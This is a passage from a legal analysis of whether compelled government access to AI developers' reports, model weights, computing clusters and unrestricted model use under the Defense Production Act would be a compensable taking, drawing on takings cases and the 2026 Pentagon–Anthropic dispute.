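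The Federal Circuit held in *Commonwealth Edison v. United States* (2001) that a duty to pay money isn't a taking unless it targets a particular piece of property or a particular fund. Congress therefore hadn't taken property when it made electric utilities help pay to clean up uranium-processing plants. A developer that pays engineers and lawyers to answer the government's questions is in much the same position.

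### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Supreme Court's main decision on secrets that a company gives to the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to get the federal registration it needed to sell its pesticides. It had spent more than $23.6 million developing this data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could later use the data to assess a competitor's application and could publish some of it.

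The Court held that the data was property to the extent that Missouri law protected it as a trade secret. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so an owner who can no longer keep it from them has lost the property. The Court then applied the *Penn Central* factors and decided the case on one of them alone, the owner's reasonable expectations. Monsanto's reasonable expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted each piece of data.

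Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law had no provision on what the EPA could do with the data. A general criminal statute barred officials from revealing trade secrets, but the Court didn't consider it a promise to Monsanto. Without an express promise, the company couldn't reasonably expect the EPA to keep the data to itself, so using or disclosing it wasn't a taking.

From then until the end of September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets. The EPA could not disclose those secrets, or use them to assess another company's application without permission. The Court held that this was an explicit promise, and that breaking it could be a taking.

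Congress changed the law again in 1978. Companies got ten years of exclusive use for some data. After that, the agency could use the data when considering competitors' applications, and the competitors might have to pay for that use. The law also allowed wider disclosure of the data. Monsanto knew these terms and chose to submit data in return for the right to sell its products, so it had no takings claim for data it submitted after the change.

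Section 705 expressly promises confidentiality, which puts an AI developer closest to Monsanto's position between 1972 and 1978. If a developer reported a new training method in March and asked for confidential treatment, and Congress ordered Commerce in September to publish all such reports, the developer would have a strong claim to compensation because it disclosed the secret before the rules changed.

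A developer's claim for compensation is less certain if the president uses the existing exception in section 705 to publish the developer's method for the sake of national defense. The government would argue that the developer knew about the exception, just as Monsanto knew the terms after 1978. But Monsanto chose to submit its data and got a pesticide registration in return. A developer answers because refusing is a crime, and it gets no license or other benefit, so knowing about the exception doesn't amount to agreeing to the taking.

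Later decisions support the developer. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish. The judges disagreed about the reasoning, but a majority concluded that the law took the companies' trade secrets. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court said *Monsanto* involved a valuable government benefit, the right to sell dangerous pesticides, and refused to treat the sale of raisins as a similar benefit.

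The developer has no good claim to compensation if officials only read its answers and use them to make policy, because competitors still don't know the secret. The claim is strong if Commerce gives the training method to a rival that builds models for the Pentagon, because that rival then knows the secret, even if the public never learns it. A leak by a single official would be a crime, but the government usually owes compensation only for what its officials had authority to do.

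### Free books for the Library of Congress

Anyone who publishes a copyrighted work in the United States is supposed to give the Library of Congress two copies. In 2018 the Copyright Office demanded copies of more than 300 books from Valancourt Books, a small press in Virginia that revives forgotten fiction and prints its books to order. The press said it couldn't afford to give them away. It faced fines if it refused, so it sued.

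In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the government's demand for copies of Valancourt's books was an unconstitutional taking. Following *Horne*, it treated the books as ordinary personal property that the government wanted to acquire without paying. The government argued that publishers gave up the copies in exchange for copyright. The court rejected this because an author gets copyright automatically on creating a work and keeps it whether or not anyone sends in the copies, so Valancourt would have received nothing for its books.

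Once the court decided that the government was appropriating property, it didn't weigh the *Penn Central* factors, so the press didn't have to show that it had lost a large share of its business or had expected the government to leave it alone. That makes the case attractive to an AI developer, whose losses may be small compared with the value of the company.

But *Valancourt* concerned physical books. A publisher that hands over a printed book has one fewer to sell, whereas a developer that sends the government a copy of its model weights still has the weights and can go on selling access to the model. The government can argue that it has taken nothing except perhaps the hard drive, which might be worth $200. On this view, the weights are only a trade secret, and whether forcing the developer to share them is a taking depends on the test in *Monsanto*.

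The developer can reply that the government obviously wants the weights, not the drive. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, so the developer has lost its power to decide who can run it. This seems the better description, but to accept it a court would have to go further than the D.C. Circuit did in *Valancourt*. The Federal Circuit, which would hear an appeal over compensation, also doesn't have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

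### Four demands on one developer

If Commerce uses section 705 to demand a summary of a developer's training runs, including their dates, the computing power they used and the developer's plans for the next six months, the developer can't recover the cost of writing it. The developer wrote the summary for the government and would never have sold it, unlike Valancourt's books.

A report may contain information that competitors would value, such as a plan for a training run ten times larger than the developer's last one. If Commerce keeps the plan confidential, the developer loses nothing. If Commerce publishes the plan while it is still secret, the developer can rely on *Monsanto* to seek compensation, but it would have to show what a few months' warning was worth to its competitors. It would also have to exclude from its claim anything it had already announced.

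A footnote in *Monsanto* supports the government's position on red-team results. The Court distinguished data that helps competitors from data that deters customers. If publication reveals that a pesticide is harmful and sales fall, the company hasn't lost a trade secret, because its product was worth less all along. By the same reasoning, a developer can't claim compensation for sales it loses because the public learns that its model gives useful advice on making a biological weapon.

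The methods behind those results may still be trade secrets. A developer might have spent two years building a set of 50,000 test questions and software that automatically finds weaknesses in a model. A competitor could use both to improve its own models. If officials disclosed them, the developer would have a much better claim to compensation than for the embarrassing results. The developer should therefore put the methods and results in separate documents and request confidential treatment for both.

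A requirement to run new tests raises a statutory problem before a constitutional one. Section 705 lets officials obtain information and require reports, which normally covers information that a company has or can compile, not the results of experiments it has never run. Officials could reply that answering any question takes some work, and that companies could easily defeat a reporting power by avoiding learning anything awkward. This argument is reasonable for a short standard test but weak for a project that would occupy a research team for months.

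If the demand is lawful, the developer will probably have to bear the cost. Running tests on 2,000 AI chips for two weeks would cost about $2 million at $3 per chip per hour (2,000 × 336 hours × $3). That is far more than a survey would cost, but the developer would still be spending money on its own staff and machines to meet a legal duty. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires the government to pay the prevailing rate to companies it orders to help with surveillance, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act has no such requirement.

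The analysis could change if government testers came in and used the developer's machines. In *Cedar Point*, the Supreme Court said that when the government gives outsiders access to private property, it can be a physical taking even if the access is temporary. The Court also said that reasonable searches generally aren't takings, and neither are health and safety inspections that a business accepts in return for a license or permit. A short, supervised visit under section 705 would probably count as a reasonable search, but it would be much harder to classify a month-long takeover of part of a data center as one.

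Requiring a developer to deliver a model for government testing fits section 705 least well. The section lets officials "inspect" property, which suggests looking at it where it is. The government could argue that weights are records and that section 705 refers to certified copies of records. But a company provides such a copy so that it can keep the originals, and the section doesn't clearly require it to give the government a working duplicate of a product. It would be safer for officials to test the model through the developer's own servers, which would let them see how it behaves without holding the weights.

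If a court did allow a demand for the weights, the developer would have its strongest takings claim of the four. It would rely first on *Valancourt*, under which the taking would occur when the government got the copy, even if nobody else ever saw it. If the court treated the demand only as the sharing of a trade secret, the developer would rely on *Monsanto* instead, and might have to wait to bring a claim until officials let a competitor use the secret.

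How much the developer would recover is less clear. A copy that testers use for 30 days on an isolated computer and then delete is worth much less than a copy the government can keep. The military might also want to use the model in its own operations, which is a different demand from testing it. In either case, an agency that wants weights would benefit from a written agreement on who may use them, for what purpose and for how long, because an open-ended demand looks most like the acquisition of a product.

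### Access before release in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to share their most capable models with the government before public release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary disclosure. Defense One (2026) reported that the order encourages 30 days of government access before release and limited early access for certain critical infrastructure operators. The order forbids agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements.

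Officials had wanted more time. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it on May 21 after the president reportedly worried about competition from China. The signed order kept a classified government review of the models.

A developer that voluntarily shares a model has no takings claim, for the same reason that American Smelting couldn't recover more for copper it had agreed to sell. The government can ask for access that section 705 might not let it demand, without showing that the request would help administer the DPA.

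A developer that volunteers a model or test results under the 2026 order also gives up the automatic protection of section 705's confidentiality rule, which covers information "obtained under this section." Without an express promise from officials, the company could be in the position Monsanto was in before 1972. Early access for infrastructure operators makes confidentiality more important, because those operators are often private companies and some may have their own AI businesses.

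It is harder to tell whether the arrangement is voluntary in practice, because a developer might share a model only out of fear of what officials would do if it refused. The developer could then cite *Eastern Air Lines*, in which an appeals court treated polite requests as compulsion because officials were ready to issue formal orders. It would need evidence of a real threat, such as a message linking access to the model with permission to release it, because general anxiety about what officials might do wouldn't be enough.

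The government would then want to argue that early access was a fair exchange for permission to sell a dangerous product, as Monsanto's data was. But the order forbids licensing, so officials can't easily say that a developer received a license in return. They could instead point to the danger of the models, since an AI system that can find weaknesses in critical software is closer to a pesticide than to a raisin. Monsanto, however, had applied for a registration under a law that set out what the company would get and what the EPA could do with its data.

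## Compelled access to computing capacity

The government can't run a copy of an AI model without compute (processing capacity), and training a new model takes far more. If officials couldn't buy enough compute, they could use the DPA to obtain chips that a chipmaker hasn't yet delivered, that a cloud company is renting out, or that an AI developer is using to train a model. Chips on order and cloud rentals can be valued using the prices of similar transactions, and customers bear most of the loss when a DPA order displaces them. A developer's own cluster has no rental price, and the developer bears the loss itself.

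### Chips on order

Rated orders are well suited to obtaining chips that haven't been delivered yet. Suppose a chipmaker is due to deliver 10,000 AI chips to a cloud company in March, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 4,000 of the same chips for the same month. If the chipmaker can't supply both buyers on time, the Pentagon gets its 4,000 chips and the cloud company waits for part of its order. The chips are a standard product, so the DPAS rules tie the Pentagon's price to what other buyers pay.

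Prices vary among other buyers. The largest customers order far in advance, often buy complete servers, and keep their terms secret. The Pentagon would ask for the price the chipmaker charges for other orders of thousands of chips, and the chipmaker would reply that those customers committed a year ahead.

In a shortage, the chipmaker's price could also fall below the market price. Suppose it charges regular customers $30,000 a chip to keep their goodwill, while resellers charge $40,000. The DPAS rule would limit the chipmaker to charging the Pentagon about $30,000, but the chipmaker could argue that fair market value is $40,000. That would be hard to argue if it was choosing to sell thousands of identical chips at the lower price.

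The cloud company probably can't recover from the government for the delay, because under *Omnia* the government has taken the chips, not the cloud company's contract. But if ownership passed to the cloud company when the chipmaker shipped the chips, and officials then diverted the truck to a military contractor, the government would have taken the cloud company's property.

The Act also has a geographic limit. Factories in Taiwan make many of the AI chips that US companies design, and a US rated order can't compel them. Officials can use the Act to change who gets a US company's chips, but it is much less useful for increasing production.

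### The Nvidia discussions

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Washington Post then reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening to use the DPA to get Huang his job back. According to Cook's *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (2026), the Post cited three people familiar with the matter. A Defense Department official said the conversations "never happened" and that none of the officials named had made such a proposal.

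The Act gives officials no power to reinstate an executive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* makes this point, and section 101(a) supports it by excluding employment contracts from the priority power. A company that received such an order should ask a court to block it rather than sue for compensation.

Cook also reports that an unnamed administration official told the Post the government could use the law to make Nvidia devote more of its output to military work, which would reduce its profits. Title I does let officials do something like this, by placing rated orders for military chips or directing the company to change what it makes.

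Whether Nvidia could recover the lost profits would depend on what officials ordered it to supply. If they ordered its standard chips at the usual price, it would lose little. If they made it replace a product that earns $20,000 a chip with a military one that earns $5,000, it would lose $15,000 on every chip, but mostly on sales it had not yet made. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), a case about a ban on selling eagle feathers, the Supreme Court called lost future profits "a slender reed upon which to rest a takings claim" when the owner keeps the property.

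The Post describes a threat, and neither article reports an actual order. A threat alone does not take property. If Nvidia had signed a military contract to end the threat, it would have had the same difficulty as General Motors in showing that its consent wasn't real. It could also have argued that an order meant to influence its board wasn't issued "to promote the national defense." The argument is good in principle, but the statute leaves that judgment to the president, and Nvidia would have needed evidence of the motive.

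### Dodge's public cloud

In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) proposed that the government use the Act to buy AI chips and run its own cloud service. The government would be the main user at first, but Dodge hoped to open the service to outside researchers and weaken a few companies' dominance of cloud computing.

The proposal rests mainly on Title III, which lets the president buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item" for government use or resale. Dodge argues that AI chips qualify because defense agencies increasingly depend on AI. In 2003 Congress widened the Act's definition of national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, which covers "cyber-based" systems.

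Before buying, the president would have to determine that the chips are essential to national defense, that industry wouldn't otherwise supply enough, and that a Title III purchase is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to get them. Actions above $50 million need Congress's approval. The president can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or after determining that a shortage would severely impair national defense, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

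Title I would then move the government's order ahead of other buyers' orders. Like the Congressional Research Service, Dodge treats the scarcity findings as a condition of any Title I order, although the statute's text applies them more narrowly. Dodge acknowledges that government purchases could displace important private uses of scarce chips.

The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, for which Congress appropriated $588 million in fiscal 2024. Dodge cites a price of up to $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. At that price, the appropriation would buy 19,600 chips, leaving nothing for buildings, power or networking, and $50 million would buy fewer than 1,700. Dodge therefore suggests that Congress enlarge the fund and raise the limit for chips, as it once did for radiation-hardened electronics.

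Dodge doesn't discuss takings. A chipmaker that willingly sells under Title III has no takings claim, but one that sells only because it received a rated order has made a compelled sale and could dispute the price. The paper's most contentious suggestion is that officials could negotiate a discount by relying on the government's power to use patented inventions without permission. The law behind that power, 28 U.S.C. 1498, entitles patent owners to "reasonable and entire compensation," so the threat is weaker than it sounds. A chipmaker could also insist on its regular terms, unless Commerce directed otherwise.

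The plan's broader purpose weakens its legal case. Chips for military and intelligence agencies clearly serve national defense, but cheaper computing for university researchers and startups is harder to describe that way. An unwilling chipmaker could quote Dodge's own argument about market power to show that officials wanted to change the industry's structure. If defense agencies used much of the capacity, a court would probably still defer to the president.

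### Capacity that a cloud company rents out

Officials who need compute quickly would probably rather rent it than build data centers. A rated order can cover services. A cloud company already sells the service the government wants, so it would have trouble rejecting the order on the grounds that it doesn't supply the item. An allocation order could go further and reserve part of the company's capacity for later rated orders.

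Cloud companies usually charge several prices that could serve as a benchmark for compensation. A customer might pay $4 per chip per hour with no commitment, $2.50 under a three-year contract, or $1.50 for capacity that the company can take back at short notice. A rated order for 5,000 chips for two months doesn't match any of these. The government can't fairly claim the $1.50 rate, because the company can't interrupt a rated job for a better customer. The $4 rate fits the short commitment, but few customers rent 5,000 chips that way, and a large order might earn a discount.

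A cloud company that receives a fair rate loses mainly the goodwill of the customers it displaces. Those customers, like the biotech firm that lost its $2 rate, bear most of the immediate cost and will rarely recover it from anyone. The company bears more of the loss if officials reserve capacity and then leave it idle.

### A developer's cluster in the middle of a training run

A developer's own cluster is the hardest computing capacity for officials to obtain under the DPAS rules. Suppose a developer is using 40,000 chips to train a model, and officials want 10,000 of them for 30 days. If the developer has never rented out machine time, it can reject a rated order on the ground that it doesn't supply that service. It can also cite the exception for things a company makes only for its own use, though Commerce could override either ground.

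An allocation order fits better, since section 101(a) covers "materials, services, and facilities" and doesn't require an existing seller. But allocation is meant for cases where priority ratings wouldn't work well enough, so the developer would ask why officials hadn't placed rated orders with cloud companies first. The officials might have a good answer if they needed thousands of chips connected closely enough to train a single model, and no cloud company had such a cluster.

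The developer has no rental price for the government to match, so cloud rates are the obvious substitute. At $3 per chip per hour, renting 10,000 chips for 720 hours would cost $21.6 million. That would pay for the use of the machines, but not for interrupting the run.

The cost of an interruption depends on the technical details. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so stopping a run usually destroys only the work done since the last copy. Continuing the run on the other 30,000 chips may take days of engineering, and if the software can't be adapted, those chips may sit idle for the month too. A delayed release could cost more than all the other losses combined, especially if a competitor's model comes out first.

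A court would probably treat the late release as a consequential loss, which just compensation generally excludes. The developer has a better argument for the idle chips, because nobody could use 10,000 chips from the middle of a working cluster without affecting the rest. The government would still say that it had used 10,000 chips and should pay only for those.

The developer would be worse off if the government ordered it to stop training but did not use its machines. If officials paused the run to free up electricity for a military base, they would rely on *Central Eureka*, in which the government closed gold mines but never used them. The developer might lose the same month and receive no compensation.

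### When using a server counts as occupying it

Suppose officials paid the developer $1.50 per chip per hour, half the market rate, leaving it $10.8 million short. If running a government workload on a private server is a physical taking, the developer can recover that sum. If it is only a service the government has ordered, the developer would probably have to rely on *Penn Central*, and the loss is only about 0.02 percent of the value of a $50 billion company.

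The main authority for treating the workload as an occupation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982). Jean Loretto owned a five-story apartment building in Manhattan with a cable less than half an inch thick running along its roof. Cable companies had usually paid landlords 5 percent of their revenue from a building. A New York law that took effect in 1973 barred landlords from interfering with the equipment, and a state commission set the normal payment at $1.

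The Court ruled for Loretto, six to three. It reasoned that an owner normally has rights to possess, use and dispose of property, and that a permanent occupation destroys all three in the occupied space, while a regulation may limit only one. The size of the space can affect how much compensation is due but not whether there was a taking, and the Court left the state courts to decide how much was due.

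One footnote in *Loretto* supports compensation for compelled access to compute, though another points the other way. In the first, the Court rejected the argument that Loretto was owed nothing because she could avoid the law by no longer renting to tenants. That argument, it said, would also let the government requisition apartments as permanent government offices. A cloud company ordered to give the Pentagon exclusive use of 5,000 chips indefinitely could similarly argue that it doesn't give up its right to payment by being in the rental business.

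The other footnote helps the government. The Court said that a law requiring landlords to provide cable equipment themselves might raise a different question, because the landlords would own the equipment and decide where to put it. A cloud company that runs a government job on its own servers keeps similar control, since it chooses and repairs the machines and can move the job elsewhere. That makes the arrangement look more like a service.

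The technical arrangements could therefore decide the case. If officials bolted their own locked servers into a data center, *Loretto* would apply almost directly. If they took sole control of the developer's machines and shut its staff out, as they might for classified work, the developer would have a strong claim even if the government brought in no equipment. It could compare the order to the coal mine seizure in *Pewee*, which *Loretto* describes as an actual taking of possession and control. If officials only sent the developer a computing job and received the results, its claim would be much weaker.

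In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court found a taking because military planes flew so low and so often over a farm, though they never touched the ground. Owners of computing capacity could cite that case if the government argued that software doesn't physically occupy anything. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's state trespass claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had neither damaged its computers nor impaired how they worked. A job that fills 10,000 processors for a month keeps the owner from using them, so it is much closer to an occupation than those emails were.

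### Temporary access after *Cedar Point*

*Loretto* (1982) concerned permanent occupations, and the Court said that temporary invasions required a more complex balancing of factors. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought this distinction made little sense, partly because New York's law would stop applying if Loretto's building were no longer residential. A 30-day government computing job would have been a difficult case under the *Loretto* rule.

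The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) made it easier for owners to show that compelled access is a taking. California let union organizers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. According to Tovar Jensen's *U.S. Supreme Court Says Regulation Granting Unions Access to Private Farms*, the Court held, six to three, that this was a physical taking in itself. The state had taken the growers' right to keep people off their land and given it to the organizers. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cedar Point Nursery et al. v. Hassid et al* explains that the length of the access affected only how much compensation the owner should receive.

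A developer would argue that an order to open its cluster takes the same right to exclude. The blog post *Well you really can say keep out in California* (2021) quotes the majority's description of past cases as invasions "by plane, boat, cable, or beachcomber," and a network connection seems like a small addition to that list. But every example involved land. *Horne* protects personal property such as raisins from appropriation, but the raisin growers had to give up title to their crop, while the developer gets its chips back. The developer probably has the stronger argument, since a month of exclusive use is valuable whether the property is a field or a server. A court could still hesitate to extend *Cedar Point* from people entering a farm to programs running on a machine.

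### Invited tenants and forced ones

The government would rely on *FCC v. Florida Power Corp.* (1987) to argue that it is only a customer. The utility had agreed to let cable companies attach wires to its poles for more than $5 a pole each year, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cut the rent to $1.79. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had also written *Loretto*, distinguished the cases for the Court by contrasting "a commercial lessee" with "an interloper with a government license." The utility had invited the cable companies in, so regulating their rent wasn't a physical taking.

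*FCC v. Florida Power Corp.* helps the government when a cloud company already has a Pentagon contract and officials add a priority rating to it, because the company chose this customer and the rating changes only whose job runs first. The case is much less useful to the government when the company never agreed to rent to the Pentagon, because the Court expressly left open what would happen if the FCC forced a utility to accept or keep an attachment to its poles.

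In 1996, Congress required utilities to give cable companies access to their poles. In *Gulf Power Co. v. United States* (1999), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that forced access was a taking, but upheld the law because it provided a way to get compensation. In *Alabama Power Co. v. FCC* (2002), the same court held that a utility could get more than the regulated rent only if it showed that a pole was full and that either another buyer was waiting for the space or the utility had a more valuable use for it.

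These rulings don't bind the Federal Circuit, but they fit computing capacity well. A cloud company with thousands of idle chips loses little by running a government job at a modest rate, but during a shortage its servers are full and other buyers are waiting. A developer in the middle of a training run is already using its whole cluster.

### Renting to all comers or to nobody

*Cedar Point* has an exception for businesses open to the public, which could matter a great deal to cloud companies. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), the Court had let California require a shopping center to admit people collecting signatures. In *Loretto*, it emphasized that those visits were temporary and limited. In *Cedar Point*, it distinguished the shopping center from the farms by stressing that the center was open to the public and welcomed about 25,000 people a day, while the farms were not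 open. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that the Court applied the same principle to laws that stop businesses from turning away customers.

A cloud company that rents to anyone with a credit card resembles the shopping center. If it rents 5,000 chips to a bank for $4 an hour, an order to rent 5,000 to the Pentagon on the same terms is similar to a rule against refusing a customer. Because the company already lets strangers run programs on its servers, it can't easily argue that the Pentagon's programs are an invasion.

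The exception probably doesn't cover everything a DPA order can do. A rated order can require a cloud company to displace existing customers, whereas a motel that has to accept guests without discrimination doesn't have to evict its current guests, and a shopping center keeps its shops when someone collects signatures outside them. The closer the order comes to reserving a whole data center for the government, the more it resembles the requisition of apartments in *Loretto*, and the less it matters that the company normally rents to everyone.

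An AI laboratory that doesn't rent out its machines is more like the farms in *Cedar Point*. It has never invited outside programs onto its cluster, so the government can't claim to be just another customer or easily rely on *Florida Power*. The laboratory also has no rental terms for officials to match. If the order gives outsiders control of its machines, it has the strongest case for a physical taking.

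The government could reply that the laboratory sells access to its AI models and may have millions of customers. But those customers send questions to a model that the laboratory chose to run. They can't load their own software or take over the laboratory's chips, so selling them access doesn't open its computing capacity to other operators.

A large cloud company may rent out most of its chips and keep one cluster for training its own models. Its claim to compensation would be stronger if officials interrupted its internal training run than if they used the rental servers. A laboratory that starts renting out spare capacity would weaken its position. It would have a price to show a court, but it could no longer argue that it doesn't supply machine time, and government lawyers would say that it had opened at least part of its cluster to outside customers.

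## Compelled access to AI models

Officials who want to use an AI model don't necessarily need the developer's chips. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to get Anthropic's model, Claude, without two limits that the company placed on its use. It never issued the order. In such an order, officials could ask a developer for faster access to its ordinary service, the same model without usage restrictions, a copy of the weights, or a retrained model. Each demand takes more from the developer than the one before, but the developer's claim to compensation is strongest for the weights.

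### The threat to Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its policy for commercial customers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military policy allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

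On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to unrestricted military use of its AI. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense contracts, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats on the day of the meeting.

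Accounts differ on how much Hegseth demanded. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), citing Axios, described a threat to make the company "tailor its model to the military's needs," which sounds like retraining. The district court described only a demand for Claude without the restrictions. The court's account is better evidence because it relies on the undisputed statement of an Anthropic executive who attended the meeting.

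Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. He also called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a security risk and the other that Claude was essential to national security. That is a fair criticism of the Pentagon, but it would be a weak defense against a DPA order. Title I requires the president to deem the order necessary or appropriate, and an official can consistently think that a product is valuable and that its seller's terms are dangerous.

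On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, concluded that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat. Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon never invoked the Act.

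The lawsuits that followed are therefore about the designation. In August, District Judge Rita Lin struck it down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably will.

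Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Those losses came from officials refusing to buy from Anthropic and telling contractors not to deal with it, so they are of little use in estimating what the government would owe for forcing Anthropic to sell.

The government came closer to compelling a sale when Hegseth declared that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon switched to another supplier, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. But Amodei had already offered to keep the models available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the Pentagon required. Like American Smelting with its copper, Anthropic would have trouble showing that it had acted only under compulsion.

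### Faster access to the ordinary service

A rated order could put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers' whenever a developer's servers are busy. Rozenshtein considers this a well-established application of the priority power, which agencies already use to buy software and IT services. A developer has no good statutory argument against such an order, because it already sells the service and wouldn't have to change the model.

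The price is usually easy to find too. Developers publish prices per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens and an agency uses 100 billion in a month, the bill is $1 million. If the agency instead gets a faster service that the developer sells at $15, the developer can reasonably charge it $1.5 million. The DPAS price rule only prevents the developer from charging the agency more than other customers pay for the same service.

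A developer that receives such a price has no further claim, even if a court calls the order a taking. Customers whose requests slow down are in the same position as Omnia, the company that lost its discounted steel.

### The same model without usage restrictions

Rozenshtein thought this was the demand Hegseth most likely had in mind. The demand's legality depends largely on whether Claude without the restrictions is the same product sold on different terms or a product that Anthropic doesn't make.

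The government would argue that the model is the same product because its weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract changes. It could use the priority power to require the company to accept the order. The allocation power may suit it better, since the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate, and officials could make unrestricted use one of those conditions.

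Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer an unrestricted version to anyone. It could cite Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court. As Rozenshtein recounts, Baker found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act broadly enough to make a company accept contracts for products it doesn't ordinarily supply. Baker objected that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to require this.

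Whether the order is seen as demanding a different product or different contract terms, the DPAS rules would let Anthropic reject it, either because Anthropic doesn't supply the item or because the order falls outside its regular terms. If Commerce overrode the rejection, Anthropic would have to rely on the statute. Its argument would then be much stronger if the dispute were about a product, because the Act's language about conditions seems to cover contract terms.

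In Anthropic's lawsuit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy technically, see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or shut the model down once it was running on military systems. Those facts helped Anthropic by undercutting the accusation that it might sabotage military operations, but in a DPA case, government lawyers would cite them to argue that restricted and unrestricted Claude are the same software. They would add that Anthropic already gave military users looser restrictions than commercial customers.

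Anthropic's best reply is that its policy excluded uses for which it believed Claude wasn't reliable enough. A circuit board maker might sell a board for radios but refuse to certify it for aircraft, and most engineers would consider a board certified for aircraft a different product even if the hardware were identical. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon seems to have wanted permission to use Claude, not a guarantee that it would work.

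Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the Act applies to AI, said neither side's argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. Baker is warier of the provision's broad wording, calling it the sort of language executive-branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is ..."

A developer could also rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that an emergency-powers law didn't let the president impose tariffs. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for national security statutes, but only a three-justice plurality supported that part of the opinion. The DPA expressly lets officials compel private companies, so the doctrine would probably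 help less here than it did against the tariffs. The government seems to have a slight advantage on this demand.

### Whether a usage restriction is property

Suppose officials require a developer to sell access to its model without its restrictions, but they pay the developer's usual price. To recover more, the developer has to identify something they took and didn't pay for.

A restriction on use can be property. Landowners sometimes promise their neighbors not to build certain things, and courts have disagreed about what the neighbors are owed when the government condemns the land and builds them anyway. In *Southern California Edison v. Bourgerie* (1973), a case about a utility's planned substation, the California Supreme Court held that such a restriction is property and that its owners must be compensated. They recover the amount by which losing the restriction reduces the value of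 their own land.

A developer can't easily use that reasoning for a sale it hasn't made. The neighbors in California held a promise that already applied to a particular piece of land, while the developer has only a term it would have put in its next contract. Courts don't usually treat the chance to bargain for a term as property.

If the restriction is already in a contract with the Pentagon, the developer owns an enforceable promise. But when the government breaks a contract, the Federal Circuit usually expects the company to sue for breach of contract rather than for a taking. It took that approach in *Hughes Communications Galaxy v. United States* (2001), after the government stopped launching the company's satellites on the space shuttle.

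Some of Anthropic's restrictions were in agreements with the companies whose platforms the Pentagon used. If officials ordered one of those companies to ignore a restriction, the government would cite *Omnia* and argue that it had only frustrated a private contract. Anthropic could cite *Brooks-Scanlon*, the case of the half-built ship, in response, because officials would have kept the benefit of the license while discarding the terms that protected Anthropic.

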